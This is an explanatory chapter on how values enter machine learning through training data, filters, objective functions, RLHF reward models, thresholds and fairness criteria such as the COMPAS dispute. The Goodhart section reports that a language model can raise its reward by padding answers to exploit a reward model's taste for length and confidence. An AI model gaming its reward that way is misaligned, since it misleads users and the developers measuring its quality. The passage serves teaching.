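Every patient in the Obermeyer sample had insurance, 71.2% of them commercial and 28.8% through Medicare, the federal programme that mainly covers people over 65. A model trained on these records would have no direct data on uninsured people. The researchers also had to choose their categories. They counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, even if that person also reported other identities. This gave them a clear comparison but prevented them from studying people with several racial or ethnic identities.

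Developers of a reoffending score can observe whether a person offends after release, but not what someone who stayed in jail would have done outside. If judges release mainly the defendants they consider safe, the records contain few examples of the people later judges will be least sure about. Developers can use data from released defendants only, or estimate the missing outcomes from similar people. A court could also release some defendants at random to get better data, but almost everyone would see that decision as partly a value judgment.

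Even when records are plentiful, labels cost money. Suppose the hospital can pay for 10,000 labelled X-rays to check its program, a tenth of its patients are over eighty, and a tenth of each age group has pneumonia. If it samples each age group in proportion to its size, it gets 100 pneumonia cases in the older group and 900 in the younger one. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a miss rate p estimated from n cases. If the true miss rate is 20% in both groups, the sampling plans compare as follows.

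| Sampling plan | Standard error, over eighty | Standard error, eighty and under |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to patient numbers | 4.0 percentage points | 1.3 percentage points |
| Equal numbers from each group | 1.8 percentage points | 1.8 percentage points |

The second plan gives the hospital a much better estimate for old patients and a slightly worse one for everyone else. The hospital can use the formula to calculate the size of this trade-off, but it still has to decide whether to accept it.

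### Who labels, and what happens when they disagree

The hospital could ask one radiologist to label each X-ray, or ask three and take the majority view. It could also let a senior specialist settle disputed images. A CT scan would usually give a more reliable answer, but only patients whose doctors ordered a scan have one, and they may be sicker than the people in the queue. Some disagreements come from mistakes that a better test would expose. In others, the radiologists see the same faint shadow but differ over how much evidence justifies the word "pneumonia". That judgment depends partly on how bad they think it would be to miss a case.

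Disagreement of the second kind is common when people judge text. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, pay people to rate possible answers and then train the model to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers for qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Training also reduced toxicity about 53% more when the researchers kept the differing ratings in the data than when they replaced them with the majority view.

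A company can use measurements like these to predict what will change if it recruits different raters, but they don't determine whose sense of an insult the model should learn. The company could reasonably choose raters who resemble the public or its customers, or give more say to the people whom the insults usually target.

### What developers filter out

Before anyone rates its answers, a language model learns from a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers remove much of what they collect. A *quality filter* scores each page and discards those below a cut-off. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, Penedo and colleagues (2024) had a language model grade about 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a smaller program to imitate the grades and kept pages that scored at least 3. A model trained on the filtered pages scored 37% on a broad test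 of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for a model trained without the filter. The grading instructions favoured school-level material so that technical papers would not dominate the collection. "Quality" here meant usefulness for teaching, and a developer who wanted a model to understand jokes or quarrels would have needed a different filter.

A *toxicity filter* removes abusive or obscene text using a list of banned words or a program trained to recognise abuse. Its mistakes can affect some groups more than others. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the word list behind C4, a widely used text collection, removed 42% of documents in African American English and only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) describe decisions about which texts to include, and whose language those texts represent,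 as political choices that remain embedded in the model.

Removing toxic text from the training data does not always produce the least toxic model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. More 4chan text made the models more toxic at first, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made the toxicity easier to suppress after training with less damage to other abilities. A developer therefore has a reason to keep some abusive text if they plan to suppress toxicity afterwards, and to remove it if they don't.

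Some filters target dangerous knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose *weights*, the learned parameters, it planned to make publicly downloadable. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the ability to security-related text in the later training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks and receives rewards. It removed both and kept the general programming material.

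Moonshot measured the filter's effect by testing models on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code the model chose. A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

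The effect was probably modest partly because the filtering came late. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text about dangerous biology before training their models from scratch, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, but they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Hacking may also be harder to separate from ordinary programming than biological weapons are from ordinary text.

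Moonshot could have removed more. It argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years, and that dangerous abilities should spread gradually. It aimed to keep open models from advancing what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it judged K3.1 Pro to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This standard depends on what other models can do, so a company with a fixed limit on hacking ability might have decided differently based on the same scores. The decision is also hard to reverse, because nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

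### The objection that data merely record the world

A defender of neutral data would be largely right to say that a hospital bill records a payment, an arrest log records an arrest, and neither contains an opinion. Nobody falsified the bills in the Obermeyer case, and more careful bookkeeping would not have helped. Good intentions do not justify changing the entries, since a developer who marks healthy patients as ill to get them more care gives the hospital false information. Some data work, such as correcting a date of birth that makes a patient 140 years old, also involves no contested moral judgment.

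But designers still have to choose which records to use, even when all of them are accurate. The hospital had accurate records of both costs and diagnoses, and a model trained on costs put different people at the top of the list than a model trained on diagnoses. An accurate record of one thing can also be a poor measure of another. A bill depends on a patient getting an appointment, and an arrest depends on a police officer being there, so an arrest log can be free of errors and still give a distorted picture of crime.

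The records may also depend on the program itself. De Unánue and Sobrino give the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a score to decide which cases deserve attention. The score influences which witnesses the staff interview and which evidence they analyse. A low-scoring case may then collapse because nobody worked on it, and developers then use it as an example of a weak case when they train the next version. The X-ray program could create a similar problem if doctors looked less carefully at patients it had not flagged and recorded fewer cases of pneumonia among them. The hospital could check for this by having radiologists read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the program's result, if it thought the answer was worth their time.

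## How an objective function ranks outcomes

An objective function gives every possible outcome a number, and those numbers rank the outcomes. If the X-ray program has a loss of 0.08 with one set of parameters and 0.07 with another, the learning algorithm keeps the set with 0.07, even if a doctor would prefer the other. Developers who choose a formula therefore also choose a ranking, even if they only meant to measure error.

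### Five ambulance times

Suppose an ambulance service reached five emergency patients in 5, 5, 6, 7 and 37 minutes and wants to summarize its response time in one number. It could pick the number with the smallest total error, but that number depends on how it measures error.

| Candidate answer | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Quantile loss for the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
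| 6 minutes (median) | 964 | **34** | 29 |
| 12 minutes (mean) | **784** | 50 | 25 |
| 37 minutes (90th percentile) | 3,909 | 125 | **12.5** |

With squared error, answering "6 minutes" gives a total of 964, of which the 37-minute call contributes 31² = 961. This large contribution pulls the best answer up to the mean. With absolute error, raising the answer from 6 to 7 minutes would increase the error by one minute for three calls and reduce it by one minute for only two, so the best answer stays at the median.

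A *quantile loss* penalizes low and high estimates at different rates. For the 90th percentile, each minute by which the actual time exceeds the estimate adds 0.9 to the loss, and each minute by which it falls short adds 0.1. The estimate with the lowest total loss is then a time that at least 90% of calls do not exceed, which in such a short list is the longest one. The service can get any percentile by changing the two rates.

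*Huber loss*, which *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) generalises, is a compromise that squares small errors but penalises large ones only in proportion to their size. Somebody has to choose the error size at which it switches from one to the other. If they choose 5 minutes, the best answer for these calls is 7.

These answers are useful to different people. The median best suits a resident who wants to know how long an ambulance usually takes. A manager planning shifts needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of calls gives the crews' total travel time to patients. The median doesn't reflect how long the patient who waited 37 minutes had to wait, since it would still be 6 if that wait had been three hours. A high percentile shows how long the worst-served patients wait. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that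 anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should state the error measure in advance or name the summary they want. Otherwise one competent forecaster may answer 6 and another 12.

England's ambulance services have two response-time standards for the most urgent calls: a mean of 7 minutes and a 90th percentile of 15 minutes. NHS Providers' *The ambulance service understanding the new standards* explains that the percentile standard protects patients whose wait has already passed the 7-minute mean. According to NHS England's *Statistical Note* (2026), the mean in July 2026 was 8 minutes and the 90th percentile was 14 minutes 23 seconds. The service therefore met the percentile standard but missed the mean standard, as it had every month since April 2021.

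### Weights as rates of exchange

Most designers have more than one goal. A common solution is to multiply each goal by a weight and add the results. An ambulance service could try to minimise

J = a × (minutes of waiting) + b × (cost in pounds)

With a = 40 and b = 1, the service should pay up to £40 to save one minute of waiting. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both doesn't change the ranking. If a programmer records waiting time in seconds but leaves a at 40, a minute is worth £2,400. A goal that the formula leaves out has a weight of zero.

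A plain average also weights each group by its size. Suppose again that a tenth of the hospital's patients are over eighty, and a new version of the X-ray program raises the error rate by 5 percentage points for them but lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. The overall error rate falls by 0.4 points, so the new version looks better. If the developers gave the two age groups equal weight, the average would rise by 2 points and the new version would look worse.

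A weighted sum cannot represent some reasonable preferences, whatever its weights. For example, one plan for stationing ambulances might save city callers 10 minutes and rural callers nothing, a second might do the reverse, and a third might save both groups 4 minutes. If the city has weight w and the countryside 1 − w, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the third plan never ranks first, although many people would choose it. A weighted sum also cannot express an absolute limit, such as a rule that no saving justifies leaving a patient in cardiac arrest for an hour, because with finite weights a large enough saving always outweighs the harm.

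Designers can avoid this by adding fixed constraints or by giving extra weight in the formula to the worst-off group. They can also avoid fixing the weights in advance. De Unánue and Sobrino recommend training many models, comparing them on several measures and letting the people responsible for the service choose. They cite studies of public programmes in which making predictions fairer reduced accuracy almost not at all, which suggests that developers sometimes assume a trade-off before looking for a model that does well on both. If no such model can be found, someone still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness.

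### One reward for raters who disagree

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models estimate one from people's choices. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the usual procedure, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*:

1. The language model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices.
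2. Developers train another program, the *reward model*, to give each answer a single number, its *reward*, so that the answers raters chose tend to get higher rewards than the ones they rejected.
3. Developers train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry* formula, which turns the rewards r of two answers, A and B, into a probability that a rater prefers A:

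P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two options have equal rewards, the rater has a 50% probability of choosing either one, and a larger gap moves the probability towards 0% or 100%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change the probability, because the formula uses only the differences between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the reward model a proxy and not an absolute measurement. During training, the loss for each comparison is −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the choice the rater made.

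Suppose someone asks a language model for an opinion on a poem. Answer A is blunt and answer B is gentle, and 60% of raters prefer A. If p is the predicted probability of choosing A, the average loss is −0.6 ln(p) − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, produces this probability. So far, the reward model correctly represents how the raters are divided.

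The disagreement mostly disappears when developers train the language model on these rewards. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. β sets the weight of the reward relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, it now gives A 60% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10. At β = 10, users would see B only 2% of the time, although two-fifths of the raters preferred it. Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent projects replace the individual ratings with the majority's choice before fitting the reward, which removes the minority's preferences even earlier.

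The reward also doesn't reflect how strongly people prefer an answer. If the 60% barely prefer the blunt answer and the 40% find it hurtful, the reward gap is still 0.41. Developers also cannot tell from one comparison per rater whether there are two camps or whether everyone is nearly indifferent. Halpern and colleagues give the example of one answer worth 2 to everybody and another worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but someone who wants to avoid leaving anyone badly off would choose the first answer, and one comparison per rater doesn't provide enough information to identify it. Asking each rater for more judgments helps. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the different types of rater, while *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that requires rankings of three or more answers.

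With more than two answers, the one most raters prefer may not get the highest reward. Given enough data and a flexible enough reward model, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the chance that a random rater prefers an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose developers add answer C, a clumsier version of the gentle answer, B. The 60% of raters who prefer A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A's score is 0.6, because 60% of raters prefer it to each alternative. B's score is 0.7, the average of the 40% who prefer it to A and the 100% who prefer it to C. B now gets the highest reward, although most raters still prefer A to B and nobody thinks C is better than B. Borda scores favour answers that few people dislike, which can be a sensible compromise or, as critics object, can lead to bland answers. But here the result depends on how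 many versions of the gentle answer the developers included.

This is not much of a problem when raters largely agree, for instance about whether a summary is accurate, and Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the method has worked well on such tasks. When people disagree, a model that gives everyone the same kind of answer has to disappoint some of them. Developers can still decide how to handle the disagreement, for example by training the model to vary its answers when opinion is divided, but if they simply fit one reward, the formula determines how the disagreement is resolved.

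### Values in the reward model itself

A reward depends on more than the raters. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the starting model matters. They examined ten leading reward models based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. For 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", they recorded the reward each model assigned to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary.

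Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". In one pair that a single developer trained on the same preference data, the Llama version's top answer was a variant of "Freedom" and the Gemma version's was a variant of "Love". The difference was moderate, and even the Llama-based models' ten highest-scoring answers included more words about relationships than about achievement.

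To rule out other explanations, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant. It took about 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the gap, and that many did not close a similar gap with models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The experiment used one-word answers rather than ordinary conversation, so it does not show how differently a finished chatbot would treat its users. It does show that developers who pick a starting model for its speed or accuracy may also be changing which answers get the highest reward.

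### When the number improves and the goal does not

A proxy can be a reasonable measure until people start trying to improve their score on it. Economists and social scientists often call this *Goodhart's law*. For decades, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of urgent calls within eight minutes, and the clock stopped when the first vehicle arrived. In NHS England's *Ambulance Response Programme* (2017), its medical director, Bruce Keogh, reported that the first vehicle, often a motorbike, could not transport a quarter of the patients who needed hospital treatment. A service could meet the target for a stroke patient who was still waiting for transport. Controllers also sent several vehicles to the same patient to stop the clock sooner, and one in four ambulances turned back before arriving.

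The target's pass/fail form added to the problem. Nine-minute and ninety-minute responses both counted as failures, so once an ambulance had missed the eight minutes, the target gave controllers no reason to hurry it. The mean and 90th-percentile standards give them one. Under the rules Keogh proposed after a trial covering 14 million calls, the clock stops for most emergencies only when the vehicle that takes the patient to hospital arrives. For the most urgent calls it still stops when the first responder arrives, because a paramedic on a motorbike can restart a heart, but the service measures the arrival of transport separately. In July 2026 transport took 9 minutes 41 seconds to arrive on average, compared with 8 minutes for the first responder.

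Reward models have similar weaknesses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters may choose a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident one even though it is wrong. A reward model fitted to those choices will reward length and confidence, and the language model can then raise its reward by padding its answers. Subtracting a penalty for length is one remedy that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists. The size of the penalty is another weight, and if it is too large, the model will cut explanations that users need. (Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" encourage guessing in much the same way.)

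People can also manipulate a proxy deliberately. Public leaderboards rank language models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds that a developer can improve a model's rank by choosing which models to enter, a tactic called strategic nomination. In the poem example, for instance, entering the clumsy C lifts B above A. The paper tests a different count, in which a voter's first choice gets 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. With those points, A scores 0.73 and B 0.70, so A, the blunt answer, wins. But a count that emphasises first places gives less credit to an answer that everyone finds acceptable, so the organisers still have to decide which kind of success to reward.

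### What machine-learning researchers have said they value

Researchers also rank methods, usually by their scores on shared tests. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) studied the reasons researchers gave in 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. It analysed the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions sentence by sentence. Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise to new data or tasks in 89%, and efficiency in 84%. No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. Of the 100 papers, 68 did not mention any societal need the work might meet, and 98 did not mention any possible harm.

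Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, so the sample does not represent ordinary ones. Pairs of readers agreed only moderately about which values a given paper expressed, although they agreed much better about which values were most common overall. A paper's failure to mention a value is also weak evidence that the researchers were indifferent to it, particularly in a short paper on the mathematics of learning. The finding most relevant to objective functions is that the papers measured performance as average correctness, with equal weight for every case, and did not discuss the choice. Birhane and colleagues call that choice value-laden because it can disadvantage people who are rare in the data, as in the example of patients over eighty. They also argue that the field's values help concentrate power in large companies. That conclusion depends on how they interpret the papers as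 well as on the counts.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. Researchers in AI fields such as computer vision still emphasised performance, generalisability and novelty. Over the decade, abstracts in AI-related fields expressed seven of the ten values more often, which may partly reflect a change in how people write abstracts.

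Conference papers now often include a checklist with a question about whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. *TraceML* (2026), a paper about AI agents that do machine-learning research, answers "No" and explains that it covers benefits but not the wider harms of more capable agents. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) answers "Yes". Two papers are too few to show how common either answer is, but the checklist requires authors to say when they have left out possible harms.

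### Losses chosen for convenience

Many engineers would say they chose squared error because it is easy to work with. Its curve is smooth, so a learning algorithm can always calculate which small change to the parameters will reduce it, whereas absolute error has a sharp corner at zero. For simple models, a formula directly gives the parameters that minimize squared error. An engineer who uses it for these reasons may never have thought about who benefits from it.

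Designers often choose a loss function because it is easy to compute, so nobody can infer their moral opinions from it. Sometimes the convenient choice also has a good epistemic justification. Suppose 30 out of 100 similar-looking X-rays show pneumonia and a model gives them all the same score. The score with the lowest squared error is 0.3, the actual proportion. The score with the lowest absolute error is 0, which would make these patients look the same as healthy ones. A developer who wants the score to work as a probability should prefer squared error here even if it were harder to compute.

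But the reason for choosing a loss does not change its effects. For the five ambulance calls, squared error still gives 12 minutes and absolute error still gives 6. The choice can also make little difference. Without the 37-minute call and one of the 5-minute calls, the mean and the median would both be 6. Developers can check whether the choice matters by training a program with two losses and comparing the results for different groups of people. If the results are nearly the same, convenience is a good enough reason to choose either one.

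## How a decision threshold divides errors among people

The decision threshold determines how many errors of each kind a trained program makes. If the scores are reliable probabilities, the best threshold depends only on how bad each kind of error is.

Let q be the probability that a patient has pneumonia, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If the program flags the patient, the flag is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_FP. If the program does not flag the patient, the expected cost is q × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

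(1 − q) × C_FP < q × C_FN

Solving for q gives the rule for acting:

q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Charles Elkan derived this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). If the two errors are equally bad, the hospital should flag anyone more likely than not to have pneumonia. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1%, and most patients just above it will be healthy.

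The rule can have harsh results outside medicine. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that failing to identify a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. Those ratios give thresholds of 28% and about 6%. A court that accepted the higher estimate would treat some people with a 90% chance of not reoffending as dangerous.

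Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, discusses a bank that can wrongly reject a reliable borrower or wrongly accept an unreliable one. Past loan records do not determine how the bank should weigh these errors, and Karaca argues that their relative weight depends on how much the bank values financial security compared with taking risks. A bank that cares only about profit can often calculate both costs in pounds, but this calculation leaves out what a rejected applicant loses.

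### Ten thousand X-rays

Suppose 10,000 patients pass through the X-ray queue and 100 of them have pneumonia. The hospital is considering two thresholds. The lower one flags 95% of the patients with pneumonia and clears 90% of those without it, while the higher one flags 80% and clears 98%.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Ill patients missed | 5 | 20 |
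| Healthy patients flagged | 990 | 198 |
| Total flagged | 1,085 | 278 |
| Correct decisions | 90.05% | 97.82% |

The lower threshold prevents 15 misses and adds 792 false alarms, so it is better only if one miss is worse than 792/15, or about 53, false alarms. The rule for acting gives the same answer. The lower threshold flags 807 patients that the higher one does not, and 15 of them, or 1.9%, are ill. The rule's threshold is also 1.9% when a miss is 53 times as bad as a false alarm.

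Counting correct decisions does not help the hospital choose a threshold. The higher threshold gets more decisions right, but a program that flagged nobody would get even more right, 99% of them, while missing all 100 ill patients. Karaca makes the same objection to using accuracy as a measure whenever one class is rare or some errors are more harmful than others.

The hospital can measure how many minutes a false alarm adds to other patients' waits and how often a missed patient deteriorates. These measurements may rule out some ratios as absurd, but they do not establish how many people should wait a little longer so that one person avoids a dangerous delay. Philosophers discuss this kind of judgment under the name *inductive risk*. The calculation also treats every false alarm as equally harmful. This is doubtful in a queue, because moving an ill patient to the front helps that patient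 less when 1,084 other people are there too.

### Costs in the training loss or afterwards

Developers can account for how harmful each kind of error is after training, by choosing a threshold, or during training, by giving some errors more weight in the loss function. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that weighting the loss can make the program worse even by the hospital's own standard, although the program then learns with the hospital's priorities built in.

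They trained neural networks to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, using a collection in which about 0.3% of the training images showed pneumonia. In one version, pneumonia images had 99 times the weight of other images in the loss. In the other, the researchers trained with the ordinary, unweighted loss and adjusted the finished network's probabilities afterwards. With only two possible diagnoses, the adjustment is

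adjusted output = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

Autor and colleagues then judged both versions by the weighted loss, which only the first had been trained to reduce. Over five runs, the weighted loss averaged 0.805 with weighted training and 0.749 with ordinary training, about 7% lower. Even the worst run with ordinary training had a lower loss (0.755) than the best run with weighted training (0.796).

The adjustment formula helps explain why. Under the ordinary loss, the best outputs for images with a 10% and a 50% chance of pneumonia are 10% and 50%. Under the weighted loss, they are 92% and 99%. When the best outputs for two images are nearly the same, telling the images apart reduces the loss very little, so training barely adjusts the parameters that would distinguish them.

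Adjusting afterwards also gave a lower average loss when the researchers put the extra weight on other findings. The improvement was 6.2% for a collapsed lung and 4.5% for an enlarged heart, but only 1.4% for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. On two collections of everyday pictures, it was 27% for cats and 15% for maple trees. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller. With the same 99-to-1 weights, a measure of their usefulness rose by 5.8% for pneumonia and did not change for an enlarged heart or infiltration.

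Developers still need to account for the costs, because weighted training clearly beat ordinary training when nobody adjusted the ordinary model's outputs. Weighting the loss may also work better in some settings, because it rewards the model more for distinguishing between extreme probabilities. Autor and colleagues recommend training with the ordinary loss first and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Two hospitals with different priorities can then use the same trained model, and either can change its priorities without training a new one.

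### Why equal treatment can produce unequal errors

A threshold also divides errors between groups. To see how, consider a program that flags people as likely to reoffend, and four quantities for each group:

- p is the *base rate*, the share of the group who will reoffend.
- PPV is the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who will reoffend.
- FNR is the *false negative rate*, the share of future reoffenders whom the program does not flag.
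- FPR is the *false positive rate*, the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway.

In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the program correctly flags p(1 − FNR)N of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by (1 − p)N, the number of people who will not reoffend, gives Chouldechova's formula:

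FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose PPV is 70% and FNR is 30% in two groups of 1,000 people, but their base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ, a program with equal PPVs cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly.

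### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova examined COMPAS, the program whose score the Wisconsin court considered in *State v. Loomis*. It rates defendants from 1 to 10. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded in its investigation *Machine Bias* that the program's errors disadvantaged Black defendants. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested for a new offence within two years. They counted any score above 4 as a flag.

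| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

*Response to ProPublica*, by COMPAS's developer Northpointe (later renamed equivant), rejected the charge of bias on the grounds that flagged defendants reoffended at similar rates whether they were Black or White. Other critics of ProPublica found that the scores were *calibrated*, meaning that Black and White defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend. A judge therefore has no reason to interpret a score of 7 differently depending on a defendant's race.

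ProPublica replied that judges are the program's customers, and that a defendant wrongly labeled a future criminal has a different concern. That person wants to know how often the program flags people who will not reoffend, and it did so nearly twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. Both sides' figures can be correct, because the company calculated the share of flagged people who reoffended, while ProPublica calculated the share of people who did not reoffend but had been flagged.

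Chouldechova calculated from the formula that giving Black defendants the same PPV and false positive rate as White defendants would have required raising the false negative rate for Black defendants from 28% to about 70%. The program would then have missed most of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. This does not prove that COMPAS penalised race itself, since the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not cover.

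*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling ProPublica's data set had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error also distorted the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica had based its main complaint.

More fundamentally, both sides used arrests as a proxy for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people counted as false positives may therefore have reoffended without being caught, and uneven policing may account for part of the difference in base rates. The formula still holds for arrests, but a program that met every criterion when measured by arrests could be unfair when measured by crimes.

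### Scores without a threshold

Changing the threshold does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
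- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A short calculation shows why they conflict. Let a be the average score of people who reoffend and b the average score of people who do not. Balance makes a and b the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

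p × a + (1 − p) × b = p

which rearranges to b = p × (1 − a + b). If this holds for two different values of p, then 1 − a + b must be zero, and so must b. It follows that a is 1, so everyone who reoffends has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0.

The three conditions are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, which it rarely is when the outcome is a person's future behaviour. With equal base rates, a program can satisfy all three by giving everyone the same score, although that would be useless to a judge. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly satisfying all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. A judge who estimates probabilities would face the same conflict as a program, because these results do not depend on how the scores are produced.

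*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that developers can keep a program calibrated while equalising just one kind of error, such as false negatives, across groups. But the result is no better than randomising some of an existing program's predictions, which would make predictions less accurate for some people so that the groups' error rates matched.

More accurate predictions can reduce the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derived an equation for scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. If each departure from the three conditions gets a suitable weight, then

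sum of the departures = mean squared error × difference in group share

The group share is the proportion of people who belong to a particular group, and the difference is the gap between that share among people who reoffend and among those who do not. In ProPublica's data, Black people made up 66% of the Black and White defendants who were arrested again and 55% of those who were not, a difference of about 0.12. If a score had a mean squared error of 0.2, the departures would add up to about 0.023, and halving the mean squared error would halve that total.

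A correction that leaves the error unchanged can therefore only exchange one departure for another, and one that increases the error also increases the sum of the departures. But departures in opposite directions cancel, so the sum can be small even when two departures are large. Elzayn and Goldin say they do not mean that such cancellation is morally acceptable.

### Choosing among the criteria

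Researchers had already found conflicts of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to define fairness for educational and employment tests. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) mention that history in *The Pokémon Theorem* and prove a more general result. If two groups' data differ at all, a program can pass every criterion on a finite list and still fail another. Their proof counts any statistical difference between groups as a possible failure, including differences nobody would object to. The result is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness, but it does not show that the program wrongs anyone. The paper also shows that approximate fairness is possible, but that it reduces predictive power more when the base rates differ more.

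*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must explicitly choose a trade-off for each setting. Elzayn and Goldin describe the moral reasons for each side. If scores are not calibrated within groups, two people with the same score face different real risks, and a decision based on the score is less justified for one of them. If average scores are not balanced, people who behave alike are treated differently because of their group. Both reasons are matters of degree, so a designer can accept a small violation of one criterion to avoid a large violation of the other.

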